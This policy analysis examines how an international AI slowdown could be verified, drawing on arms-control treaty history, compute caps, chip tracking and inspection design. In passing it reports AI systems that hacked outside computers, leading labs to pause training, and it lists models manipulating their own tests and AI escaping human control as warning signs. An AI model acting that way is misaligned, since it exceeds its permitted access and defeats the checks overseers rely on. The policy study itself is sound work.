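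On 10 November, a week before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

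The incident channel does a small part of what the ABM Treaty's consultative commission did. It gives each government somewhere to raise a problem, but neither can use it to complain of a violation because there is no limit to enforce.

Britain's proposal is broader. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

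- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no cap on compute and no timetable for slowing down. Its third guardrail comes closest to verification, but having experts check a company's safety practices is different from having inspectors check whether a rival state is hiding a data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

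### A full draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and they wrote it to prevent anyone from building such AI too early.

The draft measures training by the total number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ are legal, but the developer must declare them and accept monitoring. Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10²³. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the 10²⁴ cap.

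Parties would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (AI chips released in 2022) to declared sites. A new international body would monitor those sites and the factories that make the chips. It could also carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where a party suspects cheating. Governments would keep using their own intelligence services.

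A party that suspected a violation would begin with consultation and could move on to measures such as trade restrictions. If these failed, it could sabotage or destroy the facilities of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined the treaty. None of the arms limitation treaties discussed so far gives its parties this power. The draft has an answer to Iklé's question about what follows detection, but the threat would be hard to believe if the target had nuclear weapons. A party could leave after a year's notice, and would have to spend that year helping inspectors confirm that it could not build a banned system after leaving.

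Wagman wants Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on warning signs that would lead both to slow or pause specified work, rather than set a permanent speed limit. The signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and models becoming better at manipulating their own tests. Rivals might accept this more easily because it would not restrict them at first. But most of her warning signs are visible only inside a company, so this kind of treaty could need more intrusive inspections than a cap on compute. An unusual jump in chip use, which is also on her list, would be easier to see from outside.

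### How the cap changes what monitors must find

If the cap is tighter, a smaller site could break it. The table gives a rough calculation for H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
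| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft exempts groups of up to 16 chips, probably because they would take five years to break its cap, as the first row shows. A thousand chips could break it in a month, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. If the cap were a hundred times higher, a cheat trying to break it quickly would need tens of thousands of chips and a site large enough to attract attention. Newer chips are faster, so a cheat using them would need fewer chips or less time than each row shows.

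As in Coe and Vaynman's example of warheads, supporters of a strict cap need better verification than supporters of a loose one.

### Watching chip production and sales

Chips are a good place to start monitoring because few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs. Chip factories are also large and hard to move. Governments can already track exports through customs and sales records, though they would need China's cooperation to count the chips it makes for itself.

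No international register records who holds each AI chip. Parties to an agreement could create one from serial numbers and inspectors' counts, and future chips could help by reporting their approximate location. These reports would have to be hard to fake before rivals could rely on them.

A register of AI chips would be incomplete from the start, because companies have already sold millions of them and some can no longer be traced. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure is ten times the thousand chips that could break the draft treaty's cap in a month. Inspectors could compare factory output with the chips they find, but the difference would include broken and discarded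 chips as well as hidden ones.

### Finding data centres

Satellites can already find the largest data centres, because their substations, power lines and rows of cooling equipment are visible even during construction. Records of electricity use can confirm that a site is running, if the host country shares them.

Satellites are much less useful for finding a site of one or two megawatts, because it looks like many other buildings. They also cannot show what the chips inside a building are calculating, so a country could run forbidden work in a data centre that everyone knows about.

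There is no track record for estimating how soon a rival would notice a large hidden data centre. That would depend on the site's size, how hard the rival is looking and whether anyone reveals it. The next table uses hypothetical chances of discovery to show how much they matter.

| Chance of discovery each month | Found within 4 months | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 46% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% |

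If monitors had a 20% chance of finding the site each month, they would have about a 60% chance of finding it within the four months that the fastest builders need to finish it. American satellites took about two years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but satellites now photograph the Earth far more often, so a site of that size would probably be found sooner today.

### Checking what the chips compute

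At a declared site, inspectors would need to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Today they could read the operator's records and question its engineers, but they would have little protection against false records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance at sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses the chips' built-in security features, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. If one method failed or a government defeated it, another might still detect the violation.

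A check that combines monitoring devices with repeated calculations could work as follows:

1. The operator declares what its chips have been doing and locks the records with a digital fingerprint, so that it cannot change them later.
2. Devices on the cables between the chips record the traffic, which the inspectors can compare with the declaration.
3. The inspectors choose some pieces of the declared work at random.
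4. A small computer that both sides trust repeats those pieces and reports only whether the results match.

Inspectors can look for false declarations by checking a random sample of the declared work, without repeating the whole training run or seeing the model. If 1% of the work is false, a sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one false piece.

Baker and colleagues stress that many of the verification devices still have to be built and tested against determined attack. Some chips already have security features, but a government that owns the chips can open them and repeatedly test them for weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, a government could let inspectors live at its data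 centres while engineers finish the devices.

These checks work only on chips inspectors know about. They also require a clear definition of training. Developers now improve models partly by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of that work looks like ordinary use by customers. An operator and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether it counts as training.

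### Staff and whistleblowers

People can reveal what a site is for, which cameras and power meters cannot. Intelligence services already recruit sources inside foreign programmes. A treaty could add a right to interview engineers, protected ways to report a violation, and asylum for people who report one.

Some AI researchers speak out without any such protection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the race towards self-improving AI. He did so in a country where he could expect not to be jailed for it. An engineer in a secret Chinese or American military project would take a much greater risk, and monitors might wait years for someone to come forward, as they did before defectors exposed Biopreparat.

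Interviews can also fail to reveal cheating, because a project's leaders can tell most of their staff very little. An engineer who runs the cooling system, for example, may not know what the computers are for. A project that uses AI for more of its research needs fewer people, so there could be fewer potential witnesses.

### What a compute cap leaves free

A cap limits the compute used to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, after two years a model trained at a fixed cap would match one that had needed eight times as much compute at the start. After about three years, a model trained at the draft's cap would roughly match GPT-4.

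The real rate under a treaty could be slower, because researchers test many new methods in large experiments that a cap would prevent. It could also be faster. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up AI research, and the data used by Ho and colleagues end before any such speedup.

A training cap would also not restrict improvements in data. Developers can use a strong existing model to write training material for a new one, so compute used before the treaty would still help improve models trained after it. They could also run more copies of their existing models, or give them longer to work on each problem, without breaking the cap.

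The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. But developing a better algorithm takes very little equipment, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews, intelligence and the movements of well-known researchers. Such a ban would probably restrain public research and large companies more than a small secret team.

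The parties could instead lower the cap as methods improved. With each cut, fewer chips would be needed to exceed it, so verification would have to improve at the same pace.

### Inspecting sites that hold secrets

A data centre that trains leading AI models would be a very sensitive place to inspect. It holds the models, which a thief can copy, and the methods used to train them, which would become more valuable under a compute cap. It may also process customers' private data or handle military or intelligence work. An inspector with full access to the chips could steal the technology the treaty was meant to restrain.

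Under the draft treaty, the parties would tell inspectors where every large group of chips was, and would also accept that others might attack such sites as a last resort. This list of sites would help anyone planning a strike, which is the danger behind Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. It would reveal little about giant commercial data centres, which satellites have already found, but much more about military ones.

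Military sites are the hardest to inspect. If the treaty exempted them, as the 2015 deal with Iran exempted some military bases, a cheating government could move its AI training there. If it covered them, each government would have to let foreign inspectors near computers that may hold war plans or intelligence.

The best way to handle the trade-off between transparency and security is a check that reveals very little. A trusted computer that reports only whether results match would serve this purpose for AI, as neutron detectors did for missiles under the INF Treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a device would remove the trade-off. But each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to use the device to spy or deceive. This would be hard to verify because modern computers, unlike neutron detectors, are too complex for both sides to take apart and understand.

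### How earlier treaties organised inspections

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala, compares the inspection rules of earlier treaties with what an AI treaty would need. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It came from the same April 2026 research sprint as the analyses by Tefera and Miars and their colleagues.

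Inspectors can be sent by the parties themselves or employed by an international organisation, either one that the treaty creates or one that already exists. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The 4.9% figure represents at most four mechanisms, so the exact ratio means little, but the pattern makes sense. A hundred governments could not arrange to inspect one another as easily as two can, and a violator finds it harder to dismiss an organisation's findings as political.

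By this precedent, a deal between only the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors. In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose a new body, which suits the wider coalition they have in mind.

The second finding is that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means, and all seven forbidding deliberate concealment, are in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a treaty on AI with many parties should protect national monitoring too. That seems sensible, because some of the best evidence about chips and power would come from governments' own satellites and intelligence services.

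International organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the organisation set up to monitor a ban on nuclear tests has a worldwide network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of compute, backed up by visits. But the data only cover what treaties provided for, so they do not show that remote monitoring caught more cheating. Cameras are also better suited to a nuclear store, where little should move, than to a data centre, where the work changes every minute.

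They also give three reasons why the comparison with AI is imperfect:

- **Dual use:** Inspectors can test for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks.
- **Pay:** International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- **Speed:** The inspection rules for chemical weapons have needed little change since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

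The first difference matters less for a cap on compute, and the sarin example overstates it because chemical inspectors also monitor ingredients with ordinary industrial uses. The second may be the easiest of the three to solve with money, since a treaty body would need perhaps hundreds of specialists rather than a whole industry. Speed is a problem for any AI treaty, because even a simple cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and a treaty that needs every party's consent to change its limits could fall behind.

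Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspection organisation with a global monitoring network that would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically. They want automatic triggers because governments have often avoided accusing a violator that had a powerful protector. But these triggers would also produce false alarms, since a company may use far more power than usual because it has launched a popular product. If false alarms were common, host governments would soon object to the visits and inspectors would be tempted to raise the threshold.

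## What the treaty record predicts for an AI slowdown

Monitors of an AI slowdown would have to work quickly, because the two leading countries are only months apart. According to Epoch AI, the United States has developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

More recent measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models differ. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a US government test in April 2026 put the Chinese model eight months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best downloadable Chinese model was 93 days behind the best public American one on 3 December, though he adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s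 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks export controls and a crackdown on copying American models could widen the gap to nine months.

The lead also depends on the skill tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a Chinese model released in July reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, but the true figure could be half or twice that.

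Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, and one with a year's lead could complete tasks about 4.5 times as long.

### Rough AI values for the bargaining model

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cheats if the expected gain from success outweighs what it would lose when the deal ends. Suppose each period is one month, and ignore the cost of the secret project. Monitoring then deters cheating if the monthly chance of detection, τ, satisfies

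τ ≥ λ(g − 1) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the monthly chance that the secret project succeeds, and g is the value of success divided by the value of the deal. Success means a lead that the other side cannot quickly offset. A project that takes a year on average has a λ of 1/12.

| Average time to succeed | Detection needed per month if g = 2 | If g = 5 | If g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 7% | 15% |
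| 2 years | 4% | 17% | 39% |
| 1 year | 9% | 36% | 82% |
| 6 months | 20% | 80% | No chance is high enough |

A year is a plausible guess for a Chinese project that must build a large data centre in about four months and then close a seven-month gap. Nobody has measured g, but a government that expects AI to bring ordinary economic and military gains might put it near 2, and one that expects the winner to dominate the world might put it at 10 or more.

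The time it took to detect cheating in earlier cases gives a rough idea of how well monitors have done. The last column shows the constant monthly chance of detection that would produce each delay on average.

| Violation | Detection lag | Equivalent chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 2 months | 50% |
| North Korea's plutonium work | About 12 months | 8% |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 30 to 36 months | 3% |
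| 9M729 missile | About 72 months | 1.4% |
| Soviet biological weapons | 175 months | 0.6% |

Each row is a single event, and the table leaves out undetected violations, so it does not show how well monitoring works in general. But the differences in detection time are large. Inspectors made the two quickest findings, and only the one in Iraq was fast enough to deter a one-year AI project even if g is 2. American satellites and intelligence took four to five times the seven-month lead to confirm the Krasnoyarsk violation, and 25 times the lead to confirm the Soviet biological weapons programme.

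### If a violation pays off before anyone finds it

Suppose the United States stops developing stronger models while a secret Chinese project, seven months behind, continues at the normal pace. The project catches up in seven months. If the United States slows to half speed instead, the project catches up in 14 months.

| Monthly chance of detection | Found before it closes the gap, full stop | Found before it closes the gap, half speed |
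|---|---|---|
| 3%, as for the Krasnoyarsk radar | 19% | 35% |
| 20% | 79% | 96% |

The example overstates how well a cheater would do, because a secret project would have fewer chips than an open one and could not copy new American models. But if the United States cheated, it would have no gap to close and would start to benefit in the first month.

A violator that has already succeeded has less to fear from the end of the deal. The other side can foresee this, so it may refuse to sign, or it may start a secret project of its own as insurance. A delayed response makes the problem worse. If a project would take a year on average and the other side needs a year to respond after detecting it, the project has about a 65% chance of succeeding before the response.

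However, catching up by cheating would not necessarily give a country a decisive advantage. The United States has led China by about seven months since 2023 and still cannot dictate terms to it. A few months of cheating would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead kept growing. Much of the disagreement over whether a slowdown is enforceable therefore comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will advance.

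### Limits without inspections invite hidden programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the main evidence for this prediction. The prediction holds only if outsiders cannot easily see the forbidden work and at least one party badly wants the results.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification. In one of the cases, an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002.

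Many states have kept to limits that nobody inspected. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have faced no serious accusation of cheating, and the limits on battleships held without inspectors because anyone could see a battleship under construction. A high cap that only the largest data centres could exceed would resemble the battleship limits, while a low cap that a thousand chips could exceed in a month would be closer to the ban on biological weapons. The treaty record therefore predicts cheating strongly under a low cap but only weakly under a high one.

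Gordon Chang, an American critic of China's government, told Fox News in late 2023 that any AI deal with China would be "unenforceable", because neither country would let the other monitor its military software. This is a good argument against rules on how armed forces use AI. It is weaker against a compute cap, which inspectors can check without reading the software, although military data centres would still be a problem. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues more optimistically that states can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

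*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for optimism. It examines agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans, and finds that the strongest monitoring system of each type had no known major failure. These systems faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat and detected all of them. An older IAEA inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although the programmes behind them ended or were discovered before they produced a bomb.

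But Baker counts a violation as detected no matter how long detection took. He classes the INF Treaty's verification system as a success, even though inspections had ended before Russia first tested the 9M729 missile, and the United States took about six years to formally find that the missile violated the treaty. An AI agreement might fail because monitors caught violations too late, even if they eventually caught every one.

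Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states prepare for it. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial system that, though incomplete, they could improve quickly. Every strong nuclear verification system followed a weaker one, and governments gave the IAEA more powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb. But an AI agreement might not survive a similar early failure.

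### Large violations come to light, but correction takes years

The Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to recognise from space, but its demolition began more than six years after the first formal American finding of a violation. A similar delay could follow the discovery of a large illegal data centre. The accused government could insist that the site served ordinary customers, the accuser could refuse to reveal its intelligence, and neither might have a penalty short of leaving the deal.

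The United States could safely wait for the radar. A government that thought its rival was a few months from a decisive advantage would be much less patient, and it could resume its own work quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after some of their systems hacked outside computers, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

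The first half of the prediction probably applies to AI, at least for large sites. The second half probably does not, because a dispute over AI would be more likely to end in a quick collapse than in six years of negotiation. States may take years to repair an agreement, but they can abandon one within months, as North Korea and the United States did in 2002 and 2003.

This makes it important to agree on penalties in advance. Iklé's warning about restorative measures applies here, because if the only response to cheating is to restart development, the violator keeps its head start in a race it was already running.

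### A party held to a lower ratio leaves when it can

Japan gave notice in December 1934 to end the Washington Treaty on the earliest date its text allowed. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, arguing that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The paper argues that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", which presumably means holding back China's AI industry, to win a deal that binds both countries.

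The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes the related idea of easing controls on chip exports in return for Chinese safety commitments. It also considers a grand bargain on AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, but it supports talks limited to the most extreme risks. The treaty cases give some support to both positions. Gorbachev gave up the radar partly to obtain START, so outside incentives can help. But Germany and Japan came to resent limits they thought stronger powers had imposed on them, and an agreement signed under threat may not last.

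Unequal terms do not always lead to withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favours its five nuclear powers, yet almost every other member has stayed. Japan accepted a second unequal naval treaty in 1930.

The terms of an AI deal could also favour China. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An equal cap on training compute would remove much of this advantage, so the United States might want to leave. A rule that slowed both countries by the same proportion would preserve the American lead and give China reason to object.

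The Institute for Law & AI argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Two countries that are nearly even would find equal terms easier to accept. But a small gap is also quicker to close by cheating, so the close race that helps them sign could make them more suspicious of each other afterwards.

The prediction relies heavily on the example of Japan and is too simple as a general rule, but it is still a good reason to avoid terms that fix one country in second place. Even in Japan's case, resentment took more than a decade to end the limits, which is longer than most proposed AI slowdowns would last.

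### Progress by countries outside the deal ends it

Outside threats probably caused the United States to leave the ABM Treaty and clearly caused five European countries to leave the landmine ban. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived when India and Pakistan, which had never joined, tested nuclear weapons. An outsider's progress ends a treaty when it threatens a party that could protect itself better by leaving.

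For the first few years, an outsider would struggle to catch up with the United States and China, because the parties could restrict sales of the best chips. But the outsider could start from models that anyone can download, which Mozilla estimates are about 4.4 months behind the best closed models. It would also need fewer chips as training methods improved.

Finke designed an exit clause for a case in which China and the members of NATO sign a compute cap and a weaker country stays out. The outsider then obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. A party must give four months' notice to withdraw, which is how long the fastest data centre so far took to build. A party that gave notice when construction started would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave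 out the withdrawal clause.

A short notice period also gives parties less warning when one of them leaves. A departing party could build during a four-month notice period and begin training on the day it ended. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a year's warning, but it would hold the remaining parties back while an outsider caught up. Drafters could avoid this tradeoff by copying the clause in the London Naval Treaty that let parties exceed the limits in response to an outsider without leaving the treaty.

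Progress outside an AI agreement is likely to end it if it runs for many years, but is less of a danger to a short agreement, as long as the parties keep control of the chip supply.

### Limits often last a decade, which may be long enough

The Washington Treaty was in force for 13 years, the ABM Treaty for 30 and the INF Treaty for 31. An AI slowdown might need less time, because its purpose would be to let safety research and public institutions catch up.

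Finke proposes a deal with a five-year term, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the deal for two years or let it end. None of the eight environmental and arms treaties Finke surveyed specifies when it would have achieved its purpose and could end.

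A five-year agreement would be long relative to the pace of AI development. It would last 15 times as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre, whereas the Washington Treaty lasted about four and a half times as long as it took to build a battleship. A fixed cap on compute would also become much less restrictive over that period. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, developers could do about 180 times as much with the same compute after five years.

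Finke warns that if an agreement had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse would prepare for a burst of activity afterwards, much as Japan's navy designed its giant battleships before the naval limits ended.

A treaty can also last a long time while being violated, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. The durable treaties are evidence that rivals can accept limits for five years or more when both see a benefit, but not that they would refrain from cheating during those years if cheating were quick and hard to detect.

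### Civilian value, private firms and copyable software

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms control deal is valuable mainly because arming is expensive. AI is expensive too, but companies expect it to bring profits and governments expect it to bring economic growth. A slowdown would therefore cost the countries that signed it money instead of saving it. The benefit would have to come from avoiding danger, so two governments that saw little danger in AI would have almost no reason to sign.

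AI's civilian value could also help a treaty, because the parties could share safe AI services with countries that comply, as the IAEA shares civilian nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues found that such benefits had encouraged states to join earlier agreements. A country that depended on foreign chips and customers would also have more to lose from sanctions than the Soviet Union did.

Private companies could make cheating harder to hide, because their investors, customers or former employees might talk. But companies also lobby against limits, and a government may not know everything its companies do. A state could also use a commercial AI company as cover, as the Soviet Union used Biopreparat.

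Violations of an AI slowdown would be harder to correct than violations of missile treaties because software is easy to copy. American and Soviet inspectors could watch missiles being cut up, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of an AI model. After a successful secret training run, the violator could close the data centre and still keep the model. Any remedy would have to come before training ended or restrict the chips needed to run the model widely.

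Copying can also shorten a cheater's lead. A rival might steal the model or, if the cheater offered it to the public, train its own model on the answers. Training on answers would not work if a government used the model only in secret.

### Whether an unsafe system would also endanger the cheat

Some people argue that a state would gain little by secretly building an AI it could not control. That would change the payoffs of the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* begins with an example about nuclear weapons, in which a state that builds them lowers its own payoff by 1 and, if it builds alone, takes 2 from its rival. The third column below adds an invented danger from AI that lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 if one builds and by 2 if both do.

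| Outcome for a state | Without the danger | With the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 1 | −0.5 |
| It refrains and its rival builds | −2 | −3.5 |
| Both build | −1 | −3 |

Without the danger, a state does better to build whether or not its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. With the danger, a state does best to refrain if its rival refrains, but it still does better to build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Restraint can then last if each side is confident that the other will refrain, and verification provides that confidence.

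Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes the AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter in which cooperation would produce the most growth but both countries choose sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from an ethics group at KU Leuven, argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but treats as a separate question whether they hold today. Mathematics alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is and how much each government thinks it could win.

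An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even if they know AI is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. But a state that cheats would suffer a catastrophe too, so it can disregard the risk only if it expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed that expectation in September 2026 when he rejected a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

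Shared danger would also make monitoring easier. In the model, if fear of an accident reduced g from 5 to 2, the detection chance needed to deter a one-year project would fall from 36% a month to 9%. But this works only if the people deciding whether to cheat believe that their own system is dangerous. Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons programme after an accident killed people in Sverdlovsk, although that accident was tiny compared with the disasters some researchers fear from AI.

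Leaders may need a frightening event before they accept limits. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have had no comparable experience. It says Beijing is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development.

The Center for American Progress sees more hope, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. But the Center also thinks the party probably fears a reckless American company more than its own developers. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want American restraint, though Beijing could still cheat if it trusted Chinese companies to control their systems.
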